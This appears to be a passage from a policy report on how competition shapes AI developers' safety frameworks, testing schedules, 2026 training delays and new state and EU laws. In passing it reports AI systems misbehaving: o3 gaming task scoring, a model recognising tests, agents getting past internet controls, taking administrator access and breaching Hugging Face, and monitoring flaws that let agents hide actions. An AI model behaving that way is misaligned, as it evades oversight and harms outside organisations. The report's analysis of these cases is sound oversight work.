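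When a developer removes safeguards because a competitor lacks them, the effect on total risk depends on how many users would otherwise have found and used the competitor's model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people want help with a weapon, and only 20 of them have heard of a model that will help anyone who asks. The other 80 try Heron, which refuses. If Heron's developer removes its safeguards because the same help is "already available", the number of people who can get help rises from 20 to 100. If 95 of them had known about the other model and could easily have switched to it, the number would have risen by only five.

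Williams and colleagues add that people may combine models. One model might be good at planning an attack and another at writing the code for it, so two unprotected models could be more dangerous together than either alone.

### How a relative standard drifts

Even if every company measures risk accurately, a standard set relative to competitors' models can permit more and more risk. Suppose a company may release any model whose risk is at most 10% above that of the riskiest model already available. If the riskiest model starts at 100 and each new release uses the full allowance, the first release has a risk of 110, the second 121, and so on.

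| Release | Permitted risk, compared with the riskiest current model | Permitted risk, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 110 |
| 4 | 146 | 110 |
| 6 | 177 | 110 |
| 8 | 214 | 110 |

Each release passes the test, yet after eight releases the permitted risk has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). If four competitors release two models each, every company can say that it added only a little to the existing risk. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep".

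Errors make the drift faster. If companies consistently measure an increase of 15% as 10%, the true level after eight releases is about 306.

The drift depends on several assumptions, and it stops if any of these conditions holds:

- **The baseline is fixed.** Every release then has to stay within 10% of the original model, as in the right-hand column.
- **There is an absolute limit.** The permitted level can rise only until it reaches the limit, whatever competitors do.
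- **The allowance is zero.** European transport regulation has a principle of this kind, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.
- **Companies leave the allowance unused.** If safeguards improve as fast as dangerous abilities do, the risk of the riskiest model does not rise.

How quickly the permitted risk grows also depends on how much each release may add. At 1% per release, it would take 70 releases to double. None of the companies gives a figure. OpenAI refers to a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's old footnote to a "small" one, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly the risk allowed under either standard might grow.

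OpenAI partly addresses this problem by measuring its biological threshold against a fixed 2021 baseline, but a competitor's release can still change how much protection it requires for a model that counts as High. OpenAI must stay more protective than the competitor, which limits the added risk but doesn't rule it out, because a more capable model can be riskier even with slightly better safeguards.

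### When the defence holds

Companies can defend these clauses by adapting Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally. They can argue that if a company withholds help that is available elsewhere, it may lose customers and influence without making the world safer.

The defence is strongest for misuse of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. If attackers know about the model and can run it, another company protects very few people by refusing to give the same help.

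The marginal risk argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever other chatbots do. The same is true of loss of control, and Williams and colleagues point out that several escaped models might also make one another more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. A company that wants to rely on marginal risk should therefore say which danger it means, since the argument may justify weaker filters on biology questions but not weaker monitoring of the company's own models.

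The claim that a company would lose influence by keeping safeguards its competitors lack also needs evidence in each case. Strong safeguards can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future laws and protect its reputation after an incident. Weakening them can carry legal risk, because a company that once guarded against a danger cannot easily claim later that the danger was unforeseeable.

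### When the defence becomes self-fulfilling

Suppose two companies each prefer to keep strong safeguards as long as the other does. One wrongly predicts that the other will soon drop its safeguards, so it weakens its own first. The second company sees this and does the same, so the prediction comes true only because the first company acted on it.

Anthropic's old footnote allowed the company to act when a competitor was only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI's clause is safer in this respect because OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor has already acted.

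Anthropic's current policy includes a promise to do more on safety that takes effect only when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at the same level are safe. If every company adopted that rule and published little about its safeguards, each could wait indefinitely for the others. Anthropic recognises this problem and says it intends to produce evidence of its own safety that others can check. With such evidence, the same rule could give every company a reason to improve.

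Anthropic promises to try to match a competitor's much better safeguard, whether or not all competitors are safe, and GovAI encourages other companies to copy this promise. A standard that refers to competitors can therefore also rise over time, if it refers to the best of them.

### Whether any company has used a clause

No company appears to have publicly announced lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. Anthropic's broad footnote was in force for 16 months before version 3.0 replaced it, and in July 2026 the company still wrote that the competitive situation it feared had not arisen. In a November 2026 account of its safety practice, OpenAI describes moves in the opposite direction, such as pausing internal training and holding back the model GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its own standards.

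This is moderately good evidence about OpenAI's formal clause, because using the clause without telling the public would break the framework. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's ordinary safeguard decisions, in which the company can consider a competitor's model without a separate announcement. It is almost no evidence about Meta, whose test could exempt a model without anyone lowering a safeguard.

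A company can also revise its framework instead of invoking an exception. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, giving other developers' behaviour as its main reason, and never announced that it was using the footnote. GovAI prefers this to keeping the promise and relying on the exception, because Anthropic explained itself openly. But revision also means that competitors can greatly influence a company's safeguards even if the company never uses its competitor clause.

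A visible change in safeguards also wouldn't show whether a competitor influenced the decision. For example, The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a public model in 2026, but a company might do that to stop blocking harmless research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August Risk Report covers both absolute and marginal risk, but a company can discuss marginal risk without relying on it. Companies could make their reasons easier to judge by stating in every system card whether a competitor's model affected their choice of safeguards, and what safeguards they would have required otherwise.

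## How competition shortens safety testing

Competition can weaken a company's precautions even if its framework never mentions competitors. When a rival is about to launch, managers can give testers less time without changing any threshold or safeguard in the framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR surveyed cover when or how often testing takes place, which is separate from how long it lasts.

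### Which tests take time

Suppose Heron's developer wants to launch within a month. It can run the written biology questions in a day with enough computers, but its other tests depend on people, living cells or a finished model.

| Work | What sets the pace | What more money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated questions and tasks | Computing power | Shorten the work to hours or days |
| Expert red-teaming | How fast people learn the model's weaknesses | Add testers, who will partly find the same weaknesses |
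| Laboratory trial with novices | How fast people learn and cells grow | Enlarge the trial, but hardly speed it up |
| Retesting the final version | When developers stop changing the model | Speed up the tests, but not start them sooner |

Launch dates put the most pressure on the final round of safety tests. Developers usually begin testing on checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model still in training. Later training can change what the model can do and what it refuses, so testers need to repeat at least the most important tests on the version customers will use. If training overruns and the launch date stays the same, they have less time for these repeat tests.

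A company can start slow tests early, for example by running a laboratory trial on a checkpoint and then arguing that the finished model is no more dangerous. This is reasonable if the two versions differ little, but someone still has to check how much they differ.

The length of testing can greatly affect whether a dangerous ability is found. Suppose, for illustration, that each week of red-teaming has a 15% chance of uncovering one such ability in Heron. The testers' chance of finding it is 15% after one week, 73% after eight weeks and 98.5% after six months (1 − 0.85²⁶). If automation lets them do four weeks' work in one, their chance of finding it in a single week more than triples to 48%, but they are still about as likely to miss it.

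### Seven weeks in the lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 ability tests into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from March 2023. The lead has since changed much more often. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that 17 models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026 and kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

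The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, longer than a leading model typically stays ahead. A trial of that length begun on 16 April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, would have ended on 11 June. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

The short leads also discourage companies from delaying a release to test longer. A company that expects its model to lead for seven weeks loses about a seventh of that time for each extra week of testing, unless its rivals slow down too.

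Epoch's count somewhat overstates the pressure from rivals, however. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is too small to be statistically meaningful. OpenAI also often overtook itself, and a company's own next model gives it no competitive reason to rush the current one. By Epoch's dates, three of the six longest leads ended when o1 overtook o1-mini, GPT-5 overtook o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5.

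The gap between two releases doesn't show how long either model was tested, because companies work on several models at once. Two models released six weeks apart could each have had three months of tests. Direct evidence has to come from the people who did the testing or from dates that companies publish.

### What OpenAI's testers reported

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski of The Washington Post described the testing in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024). Their sources said members of the safety team had felt pressed to finish testing for catastrophic risks in one week so that OpenAI could meet its launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began.

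OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its Preparedness team told the newspaper that the schedule had been squeezed but one week had been enough to finish the tests, and that the company was rethinking its approach. The evidence on duration is strong because the critics and the company agree that testing took one week, though they disagree about whether that was enough.

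The Financial Times published a broader account on 11 April 2025. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the account drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their assessments. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had days to assess the model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one person who was then testing for OpenAI called the change "reckless".

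OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That explanation is convincing for written questions and software tasks, which computers can run and score, but less so for open-ended exploration by people. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

A former OpenAI employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints and then releasing a different version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. This may well be true, but outsiders would need test results from both versions to confirm it.

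The sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but eight people are more credible than one, and OpenAI accepted in its reply that testing had become shorter. The comparison with GPT-4 is less fair, because testers in 2022 and 2023 had to invent many of their methods, whereas by 2025 OpenAI had a written framework and tests from earlier models. Some reduction from six months was to be expected, but a reduction to a few days is harder to explain by experience alone.

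### How long outside assessors had

METR tested o3 before its release, but it did so "in a relatively short time" and gave the model only simple supporting software, according to *Details about METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (2025). METR expected that more effort would have improved the model's performance, so its results were more likely to understate o3's abilities than to exaggerate them. METR still found o3 exploiting flaws in the scoring of some tasks, which shows that a brief test can find real problems.

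METR's statement is better evidence than an anonymous complaint because METR made it under its own name and had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. But METR did not blame competition, and an assessor can run short of time because of its own staffing as well as the developer's schedule.

Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first had access.

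Apollo found no severe misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be being tested. Its good behaviour was therefore weak evidence of how it would act outside tests. Apollo thought a formal assessment would require substantial new experiments that would take a long time, and decided not to give one.

The short testing period affected the outcome, since Anthropic released the model without a verdict from Apollo. More time might not have produced one, because researchers do not yet have a reliable way to test a model that recognises when it is being tested. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the dates and for stating that Apollo's work was not evidence of the model's alignment.

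Outside assessors can get much more time when no product launch has to be delayed for their work. METR, for example, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's pace of research, and the company did not have to hold back a product during the study.

### Late and missing documents

Companies have also released models before publishing their test results. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, almost three months after launching the model.

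Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. By Epoch's dates, OpenAI's o1 lost its lead the same day, after 98 days. About three weeks later, Google published a short model card that did not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Before the card appeared, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already done safety testing and regarded the model as an "experimental" release (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025).

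The "experimental" label is a weak excuse in this case, because Google opened the model to free users of its chatbot within days. The label doesn't reduce the harm a model can do if the same people can use it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Scores on Epoch AI's index support that description. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5, well below the 142.7 of o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. A company can reasonably publish less about a model that adds little to existing abilities, as long as outsiders can check the claim.

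xAI eventually published a model card for Grok 4 about six weeks after it released the model in July 2025. By then OpenAI had already released GPT-5. Outsiders who wanted to judge Grok 4's safety when customers began to use it had no test results to examine.

A safety report published after a model's launch shows that the company was willing to launch before anyone outside could examine its reasons. It does not establish that testing was short or incomplete, because the tests may have been finished before launch while the report still awaited editing or legal review.

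### Was competition the cause?

Besides competition, safety testing might be short because executives set an ambitious release date to please investors or customers, or because staff are confident that a new model resembles the last one.

There is moderately good evidence of competitive pressure at OpenAI and Google. The Decoder reports that the Financial Times' sources thought OpenAI was trying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Doshi told TechCrunch that Google was releasing models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry. Her statement carries some weight because she was explaining her own company's decisions, but she did not say that Google had cut its tests. The date of GPT-4o's launch also suggests that OpenAI wanted to get ahead of Google, but it is weak evidence by itself.

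Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share listing that new models could develop so quickly that it might not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* connects this warning to the growing share of Anthropic's research that its own models carry out. If AI speeds up research, testers could fall behind even at a company without rivals.

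A prospectus is weak evidence that this has already happened. A finance professor told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose many risks.

Competition can in principle also improve testing. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but says there is also pressure in the other direction. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

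This could work for testing time only if recruits and customers knew how long each company tests its models. They now rely mostly on leaks and occasional remarks by assessors. If a company published when it finished its final checkpoint, when each assessor received access and when it decided to launch, other companies would have something to match.

### Did short tests miss anything?

Nobody has publicly shown that the shortened tests of GPT-4o or o3 missed a catastrophic ability. The best-known testing failure from that period involved an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily.

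OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had no specific test for flattery, and it overruled these testers because its automated tests and a trial with users looked good. A longer schedule might therefore not have helped.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a more serious failure of assessment, because OpenAI had underestimated what its model could do. But OpenAI did not say that its staff had run out of time, and the breach happened during testing, not after a rushed release. Critics of short testing are therefore relying on a reasonable expectation that shorter testing finds fewer dangers. They do not yet have a documented example in which a few more weeks would have prevented serious harm.

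### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models or training several times in 2026, often at some commercial cost.

| Delay | What prompted it | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | The model's hacking abilities | No, because Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | The Hugging Face breach and a possible Critical rating for Astra | Not formally, because OpenAI had not yet made the determination |
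| OpenAI pauses most work with tools on its best models, September | An agent that got past internet controls during training | Arguably, for models already rated Critical |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Probably, if it rated the model High or Critical |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei | No |

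#### OpenAI

OpenAI paused training in August, before it had determined that Astra was Critical, the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and announced the determination four days later, so the formal duty to have those safeguards began after the pause had ended. The framework gave OpenAI's leaders a reason to pause, but they chose when to pause and when to resume.

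OpenAI stopped more work the following month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI ended that run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. In both accounts an incident prompted the pause, which interrupted some testing because it covered evaluations as well as training.

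Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the most direct counterexample to the claim that companies rush their safety tests, because a fault found in testing stopped a launch. OpenAI's framework probably also supported withholding the model, though OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are adequate.

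#### Mythos

In October, Amodei defended the Mythos delay, among other decisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* that, by Amodei's account, Anthropic held the model back for four months for safety. During that time, Anthropic gave selected partners a preview so they could find and fix flaws in their software before the public had access to the model.

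Four months is more than twice the median lead on Epoch AI's index. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Epoch's figures are consistent with this. OpenAI took the top position in March with GPT-5.4 Pro and again in April with GPT-5.5 Pro. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it effectively tied with GPT-5.5 Pro, scoring 161.0 against 161.3.

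Nobody can know how well Mythos would have scored or sold if Anthropic had released it earlier. Anthropic also kept some of its business going by releasing Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in the meantime. Still, the delay is strong evidence that a company will sometimes accept a competitive loss that no rule requires.

#### Anthropic's next model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic first disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October, more than three weeks before its shares began trading, that it had delayed this stage for a new model. It wrote in the filing that the delay lasted more than a month and was meant to better protect model weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

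Amodei announced the delay to a wider public on 30 November, 11 days after the listing. The passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) adds better alignment as a second aim. Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

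Anthropic's policy did not require this postponement. Its remaining promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, and Anthropic disclosed the postponement two weeks before it determined that it had met the threshold for that category. Amodei describes a higher standard that the company had recently decided to set for itself.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but the company had reasons to worry about security that autumn. It disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had reached real computer systems during safety tests, after a testing partner mistakenly left them connected to the internet. One model used a stored password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. These incidents do not necessarily contradict Amodei's statement, because they involved models reaching outside systems and the delay was mainly meant to keep thieves out.

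Sceptics doubt that outsiders can verify Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that nobody will see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a public statement if it were false.

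Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay outright, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in its prospectus. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic did postpone something. The prospectus is weaker evidence of how much Anthropic gave up, since it does not show how firm the November date was or how much other work continued. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic continued research and development on a smaller scale.

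#### What the delays cost

Delaying pretraining hurts a business less than delaying a finished product, because the new model would still have been months from sale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the resulting delays "costly". The company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

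Investors did not seem alarmed by Amodei's essay. On the day it was published, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% according to Tech Trenches, or 8% according to Financial Times figures cited by HuffPost Greece. Part of the rise may have been unrelated to the essay, because funds that track MSCI indexes had to buy the shares that day.

The delay also came at an unusually favourable time. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks that OpenAI's own safety problems forced it to slow down by about as much that autumn, and that Chinese companies were falling further behind. If he is right, Anthropic risked less by waiting than it would have in the spring. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. The delay shows that Anthropic will slow down by itself for a few weeks, but not what it would do if a rival were about to overtake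 it.

#### Time for testing

Most of these delays gave engineers time to improve security and monitoring, but not necessarily more time for testers to work with a finished model. The clearest exception apart from GPT-6.1 Astra came from Anthropic, which delayed full internal use of an advanced model for additional testing and stronger monitoring, according to UA.News.

Anthropic also plans to try a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, Mathur reports. Work on safety, alignment and security can begin as soon as Anthropic clears the model for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

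Unlike an ordinary test schedule, the rule's 14-day period does not depend on when a competitor launches. But it is only two days longer than Apollo had with Opus 4.6, and the rule limits research but not release. Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days from every developer. An eight-week laboratory trial would just fit into 60 days, leaving four days to analyse the results.

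## What laws and outside assessors change

A company that sets its own waiting period can also shorten it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, and OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside organisations examine their work. Companies' record on an older set of promises, which no law backed, gives some idea of how they act without outside checks.

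### The promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The government set up no way to monitor what the companies did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where these showed that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers independently answered all 30 questions for each of 16 companies, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

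The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure fits those scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every risk named in the commitments, and only they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models.

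A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so some companies may have kept promises without documenting it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. But the scores also overstate some companies' compliance. Several got credit for labelling AI-made images and audio even though they make neither, and Wang and colleagues gave points for constructive steps even when a company also acted against the commitment.

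The two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the questions, partly because the commitments were vague. If two careful readers can't agree whether a company has kept a promise, the company can easily claim that it has. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar gap in 2026, with little outside checking of whether companies comply with their frontier safety frameworks.

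### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework and review it every year. The company faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own framework.

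SB 53 limits self-revision mainly by requiring developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with a reason, within 30 days. A company that revised its framework without explanation today, as Google DeepMind and xAI apparently did in 2025, would risk a fine. But nobody outside the company has to approve the change. Anthropic gave its reasons when it narrowed its security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. Under SB 53, a company could make such a change eight days before a release and not explain it until 22 days afterwards. The company also makes the first judgement about which changes are material.

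The law does less about vague thresholds. Developers must describe their thresholds, but they choose the level and the wording. They must also explain how they take account of national and international standards and best practices the industry agrees on, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). This requirement could make thresholds more precise once such standards exist.

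SB 53 sets no minimum time for testing, but it requires a transparency report before or at the launch of a new or substantially modified model. The report must cover the results of risk assessments and the involvement of third parties. OpenAI and xAI would now probably break the law if they published system cards as late as they did for GPT-4o and Grok 4.

Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also removed assessments of models used internally from the public disclosure rules. Developers send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. This is a significant gap because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during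 internal testing.

A $1 million fine is also small compared with what caution can cost a developer. In the invented example of a developer that would lose $500 million by treating its model as dangerous, the fine is 0.2% of the loss. It could still matter if a developer broke its framework many times, or if customers and investors reacted to the finding of a violation.

### New York and Illinois

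New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes many of its main obligations from the other two states' laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together work as a national standard because developers offer their models in all three states.

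Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside organisation every year to audit its compliance (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The act also has rules on keeping records, publishing the results and giving the auditor access to information, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from disclosure to verification. In California, an outsider who doubts that a company followed its framework usually has only the company's own documents to rely on.

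An annual audit is slow for this industry. At the pace Epoch AI recorded, about seven different models would take the lead between audits. So an auditor could find that a company had cut its tests short, but usually only after customers had been using the model for months.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", the act's term for large-scale harms from such models. This duty applies whatever a company has promised in its framework. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for a single violation. The act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start imposing these fines.

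The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to define measurable risk levels based on what their models can do, record how and why they change their frameworks, and send updates to the Commission's AI Office. They need independent outside evaluators for most new models, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

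The Code therefore addresses vagueness more directly than the American laws. A signatory that wrote only "significant uplift" would have trouble showing that its threshold was measurable. A signatory could still set a measurable threshold too high, so the Code's effect depends largely on how closely the AI Office examines the company's reasons for choosing it.

### Why a fine can reward vaguer promises

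Suppose Heron's developer promises in its framework that specialists will red-team the final model for eight weeks. A rival then announces a launch, and the developer stops after three weeks. It has broken its framework and could face a fine. If the framework had instead promised red-teaming "as appropriate", stopping after three weeks would probably not have broken it.

A careful company has the same incentive. It may intend to test for eight weeks, but if two specialists fall ill and testing ends after seven, it has broken a precise promise. Its lawyers will prefer "as appropriate", and the public then has no figure to compare with the company's conduct. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that its own wording was ambiguous. That defence becomes more valuable once a company can be fined for breaking its framework.

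Google DeepMind and xAI changed "will" or "would" to "may" in August and September 2025, as SB 53 was nearing enactment. The timing fits this incentive but is weak evidence that the law caused the changes, because neither company cited it as a reason and both had other reasons to want flexibility.

A company can also split its promises between two documents, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties, and its older Preparedness Framework. If courts decide that a developer must follow only the document covering its legal duties, companies could put their ambitious promises in the other one and break them without being fined.

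The laws counter this incentive in different ways:

- **California** requires a framework to cover a list of subjects, so a company cannot avoid risk by leaving a subject out. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that writes a vague promise and then boasts of rigorous testing could break this rule, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.
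- **New York** has adopted largely the same approach, with a higher fine for repeated violations.
- **Illinois** adds an auditor who has to work out what each promise means. If auditors report that a promise was too vague to check, vagueness will have a cost. If they count every vague promise as kept, the audit will make such promises more attractive.
- **The EU** can penalise a developer for failing to reduce a risk, so vague wording in a framework offers much less protection.

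Wang and colleagues recommend that companies state the goal of each commitment and the evidence that would show they have met it. None of the American laws requires this, but California's technology department will recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, according to another analysis by the California Legislature.

### Lawsuits so far

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have announced a fine under these rules by late November 2026. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI under older laws over the attack on Hugging Face, after opening an investigation in September (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

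The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. One claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a large number of people.

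California is seeking court orders, the return of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than a penalty of that size.

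OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims. The 80 incidents come from OpenAI's own reports, so they are not 80 confirmed attacks on other organisations.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is true, even a state with legal powers can struggle to get information from a developer, and a voluntary assessor is in a much weaker position to get it.

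Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, so private groups have to use other laws. Four days before the state's suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). They seek court orders, not damages.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

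Developers have used outside testers for years. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. These testers mostly study a model's behavior. An embedded assessor, who works with the company's internal systems and staff, can also examine how the company trained and monitored the model.

OpenAI tried this on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff. However, OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices they used could not leave the premises.

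The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to escape security restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. This is strong evidence that a few weeks of inside access can reveal weaknesses a company has missed.

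OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose what the company had removed.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

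| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
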